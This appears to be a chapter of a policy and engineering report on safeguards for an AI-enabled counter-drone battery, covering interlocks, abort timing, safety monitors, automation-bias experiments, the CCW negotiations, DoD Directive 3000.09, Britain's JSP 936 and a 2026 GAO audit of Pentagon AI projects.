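The cap on launches works even if nobody knows the classifier's error rate, because the battery can fire at no more than four wrong objects before a person has to act.

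A limit on duration reduces the number of harmless objects that the weapon could attack. The battery tracks 9,900 harmless objects in a busy month, or about 14 an hour. If the battery fired at everything the classifier labelled a drone, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 99 wrongful launches in a month, compared with about 0.01 in a single five-minute period.

### Arming, aborting and self-neutralising

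An interlock prevents an action until certain conditions hold. The Department of Defense advises crews to load and energise weapons as late as possible, and to treat a system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe. At the battery, a physical switch could keep power from the launch circuit until an attack begins. The interceptor's fuze could also stay inactive until it senses the acceleration of a launch and has flown 200 metres, so that a software fault in the console could not detonate an interceptor on the ground.

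Interlocks take time to release. If an operator has 60 seconds to respond to a single drone and arming takes 10, only 50 are left for the decision. A crew that faces attacks every night may leave the arming switch on. Whether a state is safe also depends on what the weapon is doing. An armed launcher is unsafe while a lorry is carrying it, but may be acceptable during an attack.

An abort command is useful only if it arrives in time:

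time to notice + time to send + time to act < time of flight

If an interceptor takes 25 seconds to fly 2 km, a supervisor who needs 20 seconds to recognise a mistake and press the abort button leaves 5 seconds for the command to reach the interceptor and take effect. If the target is only 1 km away, the flight takes about 12 seconds, so the command would come too late. Testers should time the whole sequence with real crews, from the mistake to the abort taking effect, because even if the button works on the bench, the abort might still come too late in use.

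Self-neutralisation deals with weapons that miss. The interceptor could destroy itself after 40 seconds, which scatters debris, or disable its fuze, which leaves a weapon on the ground for someone to find. Either mechanism can fail more often in war than in tests. In 2006 Israel fired M85 bomblets, which have a self-destruct device, into southern Lebanon. Tests had suggested that about 1% would fail to explode, but Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern estimated in 2007 that about 10% had failed in Lebanon.

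### A simple controller that can overrule the learned one

Engineers can put a small, readable program between the learned component and the weapon. The Department of Defense calls this a deterministic checkpoint, and gives the example of a civil standard for drones, ASTM F3269-17. Under that standard, a safety monitor tracks a complex function and switches control to a simpler recovery function if the complex one is about to leave its permitted bounds. Testers can thoroughly verify the monitor and the recovery function even though they can't thoroughly verify the complex function.

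The battery's fire-control computer already does part of this job by blocking launches into the no-fire sector, but it also needs a margin around the sector. Suppose the tracking error is up to 50 metres, debris can travel 300 metres, and the interceptor covers 40 metres in the half second before a command takes effect. The interceptor must then meet its target at least 390 metres outside the sector. A wider margin would allow for larger errors but block more legitimate shots.

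The best operational evidence for this kind of safeguard comes from fighter aircraft. Since 2014, US F-16s have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out under high acceleration and could not have responded to a warning. These cases support ranking protective devices above warnings.

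The evidence only partly applies to the battery. The F-16 system overrides a pilot, not a neural network, and it protects against hitting the ground, which is already mapped. Nobody appears to have published comparable results for a monitor on a weapon that recognises targets with machine learning. The battery's monitor can measure whether an object is about to enter the no-fire sector, but it has no independent way to tell whether the object is a helicopter. The monitor can also share a fault with the system it checks. If the radar gives the wrong position, both the aim and the safety check will be wrong.

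### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor estimates whether a picture is too unlike the training data for the classifier's label to be trusted. The simplest version rejects pictures that the network classifies with low confidence. It misses many unfamiliar pictures, because networks can classify those with high confidence too.

Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant measured the problem in 2018 on small pictures of everyday objects. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The simple confidence check also accepted 34.7% of pictures from a different collection, while their improved method accepted 4.3%. But the two collections contained mostly different objects. A helicopter against a low sun differs much less from the battery's training pictures, so a detector could easily accept it.

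Such a detector has a cost even when nothing is wrong. If it rejected 5% of familiar tracks, it would refer about 500 of the battery's 10,000 monthly tracks to the operator. That is only about 17 a day in peacetime. In an attack by twelve drones of a familiar type, however, the chance that it would hold back at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If the drones were of a new type, it might hold back all twelve.

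### No learning during a mission, and monitoring afterwards

A system that keeps learning in the field can change after testing. The 2021 precepts therefore call for operators to be able to turn learning off, and for newly learned behaviour not to affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The Department of Defense also points out that identical machines could start to behave differently if one kept learning.

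The weights of the battery's classifier are fixed between updates, so it cannot adapt to repainted drones until engineers retrain it. To reduce this delay, the Department of Defense requires developers to show before fielding that they can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Faster updates, however, leave less time for retesting. A crew can also undo the safeguard without retraining the classifier, for example by lowering its threshold after a drone gets through.

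Monitoring after fielding is meant to catch changes that testing missed, and it works best for common errors. With 99 false alarms expected each month, chance would move the count by about 10 either way. If a replacement lens raised the false alarm rate to 1.5%, the count would rise to about 149, and analysts would probably notice within weeks. But if errors on air ambulances doubled from one a month to two, they could take most of a year to notice. Someone also has to establish what each object really was, for example by comparing the tracks with the control tower's records.

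### Human supervision as a safeguard to test

Designers often treat the operator as the last safeguard against a wrong label. Experiments can measure how well the operator performs this role, just as they can measure the failure rate of an interlock. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed.

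*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

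People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore be worse than none, so a one-hour briefing on AI might not help the battery's crew. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

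However, switching was sometimes the right choice, since half the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to the machine's.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference in two experiments on simulated drone strikes (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024), with 135 and 423 participants (Houston Herald). Participants briefly saw eight pictures marked as friend or foe, then had to decide from memory whether to strike each target. A robot then gave a random second opinion. Two-thirds of participants let it influence them although they knew it could be wrong (The Engineer, *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*). Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but their final choices were right only about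 50% of the time (UC Merced, *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*).

The participants had seen images of innocent civilians and of the devastation left by a drone strike, and they took the task seriously, so indifference does not explain the result. But they were members of the public working from memory, whereas the battery's operator can keep looking at the picture and may have months of practice.

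### Soldiers and other trained users

The closest evidence on soldiers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

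Those percentages are too low to use in the battery's fault tree, because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including trials where the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Operators can also be wrong before seeing any advice. If the battery's operators misjudged 10% of harmless objects unaided, and switched from a correct judgment to the AI's false label on another 8%, they would approve about 18 of the 99 false alarms each month.

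Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44% and 45%. These figures are doubtful because the number of trials they analysed roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they may have included rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a participant who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

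The cadets' lower rate of wrongly switching is more convincing, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But it does not show that training caused the difference, because cadets choose a military career, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had done the task three years earlier. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military today.

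Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5% of the time against 4.6%. This is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the same could be true at the airfield if the classifier had passed extensive tests in a desert.

People with experience of the real task seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, and when other studies of this kind did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who had little reason to check the advice. The battery's crew would have a strong reason to check, but very little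 time to do so during an attack.

### Time, workload and displays

Time pressure can defeat a careful operator. Suppose the operator needs 12 seconds to examine a picture properly, and misses 10% of false labels after doing so. With one track and 60 seconds, the operator fails 10% of the time. With twelve tracks in the same 60 seconds, there is time to examine only five. If the operator approves the other seven on the strength of the label, the average chance of missing a false label is:

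(5/12 × 0.10) + (7/12 × 1) ≈ 63%

The operator is as skilled and attentive as before but has become a much weaker safeguard. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, harder rounds raised the chance that participants switched their answer after AI advice by only about 3.5 percentage points. But those rounds combined less time with more obscured pictures, and participants still handled one aircraft at a time, so the experiment is weak evidence about an operator with twelve tracks on the screen.

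A more accurate classifier can also make its operator less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose better training data halved the battery's false alarms from 99 to about 50 a month, but operators then approved 80% of them instead of 50%. Wrongful approvals would fall only from about 50 to 40 a month.

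Display design affects how much effort it takes to reject an AI system's recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. Rejecting a launch should therefore take no more effort than approving it. If approving takes one press and rejecting takes three presses and a typed reason, the battery's designers have made it easier to approve a mistaken launch than to reject it.

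The console could also show the picture first and the label a few seconds later, so that the operator forms an independent view. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to form one because they answered before receiving advice. The battery shows the label at once, so those experiments may underestimate how much its operators would rely on the label. The delay would matter little with one drone but a lot with twelve.

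Testers can settle such questions by running crews through simulated attacks with one, six and twelve tracks, different displays and a few planted false labels. They would then tabulate how often operators catch an error under each condition. Officials could use the table to see the workload at which human approval stops being a useful safeguard.

### Conflicts between safeguards

Human control of a weapon in flight depends on a data link. If the link is lost, the operator can no longer call off the attack, but jamming could easily defeat an interceptor that always aborted when it lost its link.

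Engineers can calculate how long the interceptor may safely continue without a link. If the last radar update showed no civil aircraft within 300 metres of the interceptor's path, an air ambulance flying at 60 metres per second would need at least 5 seconds to reach that path, so the interceptor could fly on for up to 5 seconds before turning away. A larger clear area would allow a longer flight, but there may not be one near a civil airport.

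An enemy who forges a remote stop command can switch off the airfield's defence. Authentication makes this harder, but a very strict check might reject a genuine command that interference has damaged. Engineers can reduce the harm from a forged command by ensuring that it can only make the weapon safe, not choose a new target or destroy the interceptor over a town. A wired switch at the launcher is immune to radio attacks, but it cannot recall an interceptor that has already launched.

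Cautious defaults can also get people killed, since a battery that holds fire whenever its sensors disagree may let an armed drone reach a hangar full of people. In a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov. Approvers are to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

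It is right to consider the drawbacks of delay, but for an AI-enabled weapon, the rule on repeat reviews depends on what counts as a material change. A retrained classifier should count as one, even if it runs on the same hardware and has the same overall error rate, because it may make different mistakes.

### Human confirmation or supervised autonomy

One reason to require a person to confirm every launch is that the operator may know something no sensor at the battery can detect, for example if the control tower has just told them that an air ambulance is on its way. Confirmation also guards against the repeated errors that Scharre warned about. The cadets' results suggest that trained people given several seconds for each decision can resist most wrong advice.

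The argument against operator confirmation is that it becomes meaningless or dangerous when too many weapons arrive at once. Suppose twelve drones attack, the operator has 60 seconds to respond, and a considered decision takes 8 seconds. The operator can approve launches against only seven drones, and the other five get through. Approving all twelve launches would leave 5 seconds for each, which may not be enough for a real decision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation's remark that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement.

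In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as machines become more autonomous, people should move from controlling each action to commanding, as officers do when they give subordinates an aim and constraints and leave the details to them. They illustrate this with a fictional scenario, so the approach is still untested. US targeting doctrine has moved in a similar direction. NDTV reports that the version approved in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

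In its supervised mode, the battery could launch every 5 seconds and engage about eleven of the twelve drones, if the classifier recognises 95% of them. Over a five-minute attack, the expected number of wrongful launches would be about 0.01 with ordinary civil traffic and about 0.09 in low sun, when the false alarm rate is 8.1%. Letting five armed drones through would probably do more harm than the risk of a wrongful launch in either case. Over a month, however, the same mode would produce 99 wrongful launches. The case for supervised autonomy is therefore strong during a mass attack but very weak at other times.

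The best arrangement for this battery is therefore to require confirmation by default and allow the supervised mode only for a few minutes, with a cap on launches and the no-fire sector still in force. The supervisor adds less protection than the name of the mode suggests, because the supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice and stop a mistake and so can prevent a fifth or sixth wrong launch more reliably than the first.

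The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons like this one from its special senior review if they defend staffed installations against sudden or mass attacks and engage only objects, not people. This exemption seems reasonable for a ship far out at sea but too generous beside a civil airport, where an enemy could send a dozen cheap drones to make the crew switch modes just as an air ambulance takes off.

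## Government rules and audits of weapons programmes

A developer under pressure to deliver can skip a retest or leave out a cap on launches unless a government requires them. International rules on AI-enabled weapons are general and mostly non-binding, so detailed requirements come from national policies. Auditors have begun to check whether programmes meet those requirements.

### The CCW principles and the 2025 draft

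The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, states should make risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any weapon that uses the new technologies. They should also consider physical security, protection against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists could obtain the weapon.

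The principles are not legally binding and do not specify what makes a risk assessment adequate. A developer could satisfy the wording with either a page of opinions about the battery or a fault tree based on 3,000 independent trials.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) later drafted more detailed elements for a possible agreement. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. This probably includes the battery because of its supervised mode. The battery attacks only drones, but the draft does not exclude weapons that destroy objects rather than people.

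| Topic | 2019 principles | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | At every stage from design to deployment | No general requirement, but many specific measures |
| Testing | A stage that should include risk assessment | Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations |
| Limits on use | None | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Stopping the weapon | None | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation |
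| Learning in the field | None | No significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention |
| Bias | None | Measures against biased data and against automation bias |
| Hacking and spoofing | States should consider protection | Not mentioned |
| Physical security | States should consider it | Not mentioned |

The draft is much closer to engineering practice than the principles are. Its four limits on use match the limits on the battery's supervised mode. It also calls for new reviews when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, which retraining the classifier could easily do.

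The draft's list of measures has a gap because it leaves out security. The draft does prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires, and this can reasonably be read to rule out a weapon that an enemy can redirect. But a ministry working through the list could test the battery in realistic fog and traffic without ever checking whether an intruder could delete the no-fire sector. Copying one sentence from the 2019 principles into the draft would fix this.

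The prohibition also makes test evidence more important. Officials who have tested in low sun, rather than only at midday, can anticipate that false alarms will rise from 0.21% of harmless tracks to 8.1% and restrict the supervised mode at those hours. However, the draft sets no error rate or number of trials, and most of its practical measures, including testing, are only what states "should" do.

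UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft from June 2026 and a final report from the experts' last session, which ended on 4 September. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, calls the September report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* and blames those two countries. The later revisions could have restored the security measures, so the comparison in the table applies only to the December text.

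### The two-year mandate of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the push for a one-year deadline. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

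According to Løvold, the proposal at about 2 a.m. on the last night was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The mandate that states adopted on 21 November gives experts two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

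The United States and Israel also opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The US government has long argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. That law does prohibit indiscriminate attacks, whatever software the attacker uses. Supporters of a treaty reply that it does not specify how states should limit or test a weapon whose operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

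According to Anews, the Red Cross wants a binding agreement that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict the rest. Such an agreement would probably allow the battery, but only with limits. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. That is true, but any state that blocked one in 2026 can block it again in 2028. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto, had supported a call to negotiate. They could write a treaty outside the CCW, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty and would probably stay out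 of this one too.

### Tests and retests under Directive 3000.09

For a US weapon, the more immediate rules are in Directive 3000.09, which sets requirements for developing, testing and approving weapons with autonomous functions. When the Pentagon revised the directive, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whichever acquisition route the programme takes. Testers must check that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. A trial in which plainly painted drones fly straight towards the battery's launcher would not be enough. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour when the system's parts work together, and repeat cyber tests during development.

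Engineers must test each change made after the first operational tests to confirm that it has not degraded "critical safety features", and should automate this testing where feasible. For example, if they retrain the battery's classifier, a computer could replay 10,000 recorded tracks overnight and check that fire control still blocks every launch into the no-fire sector.

The replay could succeed even if the new classifier mislabels more helicopters, because the no-fire rule and the classifier are separate. The department does not define critical safety features in the directive, so a programme might treat only the no-fire rule as one. It should also include the classifier's ability to recognise crewed aircraft.

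Much of the retesting depends on instructions from DOT&E, the operational test office that lost most of its authorised civilian posts in 2025. Weapons outside its oversight still need tests, but the armed service that wants the weapon has more influence over how thorough the tests are.

The directive also contains no numerical standard. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", but one official might accept 300 trials while another might require 3,000. An under secretary is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single threshold could not suit every weapon and site, but each approval could state its own. For the battery, the limit might be one false alarm per 2,000 harmless tracks, shown with 95% confidence. That would take about 6,000 independent trials without a false alarm, by the 3/n rule.

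### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A working group from other offices, including lawyers and testers, supports the officials.

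| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations with the real interface, procedures and training show that they can |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
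| Failure and security | The design reduces the likelihood and consequences of failures | Engineers have installed the protections, and a monitoring system is in place |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Splitting the review in two is sensible because the first review takes place while the design is still easy to change. Reviewers could ask then why the battery has no line to the civil control tower. By the second review, adding one might mean rewriting the console's software and retraining every crew.

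Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and engage only objects
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and engage only objects
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as a jammer might

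The battery qualifies with or without its supervised mode. The exemption for staffed installations may extend well beyond drone swarms, because it covers any "time-critical" attack. A single drone that leaves the operator 60 seconds to respond could arguably count as one. A commander might then leave the supervised mode on all month without a senior review, even though it would produce about 99 wrongful launches in that time.

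Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The programme should document why the exemption applies before development and again before fielding. Commanders must get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. Reprogramming the battery to fire at people near the fence, for example, would need a senior review.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules or the legal review, so it does not authorise anyone to field an untested weapon. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. An automatic six-month limit would prevent an emergency measure from becoming permanent.

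Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the review works. The department has said little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. A high approval rate could mean that reviewers were lax or that programmes fixed their problems before applying. A list of the changes that reviewers demanded would help distinguish between these explanations.

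The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover software such as Maven, which staff used to prepare targets before the strike on the school in Minab. CSIS's proposal to treat such software as a weapon system would close this gap.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest public one. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know of a revision before the public does.

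The department has good reasons to update the directive. It could add learned models' errors to its list of causes of failure with a single sentence. The annual reviews that the memorandum requires would also suit a technology that changes within months.

The objection is to the speed of the changes. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether the department had analysed how the changes might increase the risks to US troops, and whether the group that develops its autonomous weapons had dedicated staff to assess civilian harm. His concern is reasonable, because 90 days is too short to test how a weaker review would affect accidents.

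Congress could make the existing rules harder to change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the senior review into law and set criteria for testing. It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would supply much of the evidence that accident investigators now lack.

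The committee also makes DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

The April 2026 targeting doctrine gives AI a larger role and guides how commanders fight, but it does not widen a weapon's approval. The 2023 directive still requires commanders to use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing, training and approval. If testers tried the battery's supervised mode for only five minutes at a time, the new doctrine would not justify leaving it on overnight.

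The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may set its own limits on the use of its models. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The June memorandum also bars suppliers from withdrawing a deployed model on their own.

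An armed force has a strong reason not to depend on a weapon that its supplier could switch off during a war. But the supplier may be the first to learn of a dangerous flaw in its AI model. A contract could deal with both problems by requiring the supplier to report flaws immediately and a named official to decide whether to suspend the weapon.

### The British and NATO approaches

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all uses of AI in British defence, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess ethical risks, including harm to people and unreliable performance, from the start and keep the assessment up to date. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

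The main difference from the US directive is what triggers senior attention. In the United States, the trigger is mostly the weapon's degree of autonomy, so a version of the battery that always waits for the operator's approval would not need senior review. In Britain, the same version could still receive senior attention if the team rated its risk as high. The British test seems better, because an operator with 5 seconds per track may approve most of the classifier's mistakes. But it depends on project teams rating their own work honestly, and they have an incentive to rate it as low-risk. A US programme manager would find it much harder to hide that a weapon can fire without approval.

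NATO members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance then set up a review board to help members apply them, and in 2023 the board began work on a certification standard.

NATO does not approve its members' national weapons, so its principles cannot stop a member from fielding a bad classifier. A common standard could still help allies judge each other's evidence. If a Dutch battery arrived to defend a Polish airfield, the Polish commander would need to know what traffic and weather the Dutch had tested it in, which a certificate recording only a pass would not show.

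### The October 2026 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its "responsible AI" policy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets covering governance, users' trust, development and acquisition, requirements, cooperation and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

Between June and August 2025, the auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's summary of the audit, *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, lists several of these projects, including sensors to help the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle detect and track drones, target recognition for uncrewed naval vessels, and software agents for cyber operations. The vehicle's sensors would do much the same job as the battery's classifier, but some of the other projects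 are not weapons.

The results below come from *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report republished by the radio station KJZZ, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the project in operations | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
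| Requirements aligned with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up or begun to |

In the first row, a team that identified risks may simply have done its hazard analysis, and the four that found none could be more worrying. A battery programme that reported no operational risks, for example, would probably not have looked for them thoroughly.

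The four projects without aligned requirements may still have had safety requirements, for example under MIL-STD-882E. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said some of the projects were at an early stage. That might explain why three officials did not know about monitoring, but a team that puts off planning for monitoring may find that its system does not record the data it needs. If the battery saved only its alarms, analysts could not count the drones it missed.

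Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not formal rules. For weapons, however, the directive requires monitoring and requires any AI to be consistent with the 2022 plan. If any of the three uncertain officials was working on a weapon, that official was unsure about a binding requirement. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished.

The ten projects show that these gaps exist, but GAO cautions that they cannot show how widely the findings apply. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. If the ten had been a random sample, three uncertain answers would give a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for the share of projects with uncertain answers, or roughly 25 to 245 of the 378. But the auditors took one project from each of ten organisations, so a small agency counted as much as the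 Army.

The survey recorded what officials told the auditors, who did not test the weapons themselves. An official who expects continuous monitoring could be wrong that it will happen. The answers date from mid-2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for adopting AI faster, so they do not show how that strategy affected safeguards.

The Pentagon division that supports responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials from four parts of the department had problems that more collaboration could have eased.

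GAO recommended that the department give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had implemented neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The empty posts are hard to justify even on that view, because a programme that cannot get advice on testing may take longer to field its weapon.

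A more informative audit would choose weapons at random and inspect their files instead of relying on officials' answers. In each file, auditors could look for the test results, the limits on use, the monitoring plan and the signature of the person who accepted the risk. If they checked 60 weapons and found a monitoring plan in every file, the 3/n rule would put the share without one below about 5%. They could then watch a few crews at work to see whether anyone follows the plans.

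## Using the analysis in legal review

Lawyers use test results, security findings and accident records to decide whether an armed force may use a weapon, and within what limits. International law sets out questions for them to ask but almost no numerical thresholds, so for an AI-enabled weapon they have to judge how many errors are too many and how much evidence is enough.

### Article 36 and the states it binds

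Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that binds them. More than 170 states are parties, including Britain, China and Russia, but the United States, Israel and India are not.

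The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains how to carry out this duty in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). A weapon counts as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies already use it. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot simply adopt the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. If a state develops the weapon itself, the ICRC recommends reviews at the concept stage, during development and before the production contract, since finding out late that the weapon is prohibited could waste years of work. A state should review a weapon again after changing how it works, or when new evidence emerges about its performance.

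The state has to consider only the weapon's "normal or expected use", because people can misuse almost anything. The battery's reviewer can ignore a crew that deliberately fires at an airliner. But the reviewer must consider an operator who has 5 seconds for each of twelve tracks, because the armed force bought the battery partly to stop mass attacks.

Some states outside the protocol also review their weapons. The United States set up its procedure in 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. The ICRC argues that every state needs such a procedure, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) goes further and describes Article 36 as codifying an existing customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. The ICRC's argument is hard to dispute, but it does not establish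 when a state outside the protocol must conduct a review or what the review must cover. For the United States, the Pentagon's own rules specify much of this, including a two-stage legal review in its directive on autonomous weapons.

### The reviewer's questions

The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule bans this type of weapon. Such rules ban poison, blinding lasers and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. This check is quick for the battery because no rule specifically bans machine learning, and the interceptor bursts into steel fragments, which X-rays can detect.

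The reviewer next considers the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects combatants from injuries that serve no military purpose or are out of proportion to the military advantage. The battery attacks drones, so the rule would matter only if someone proposed firing it at people.

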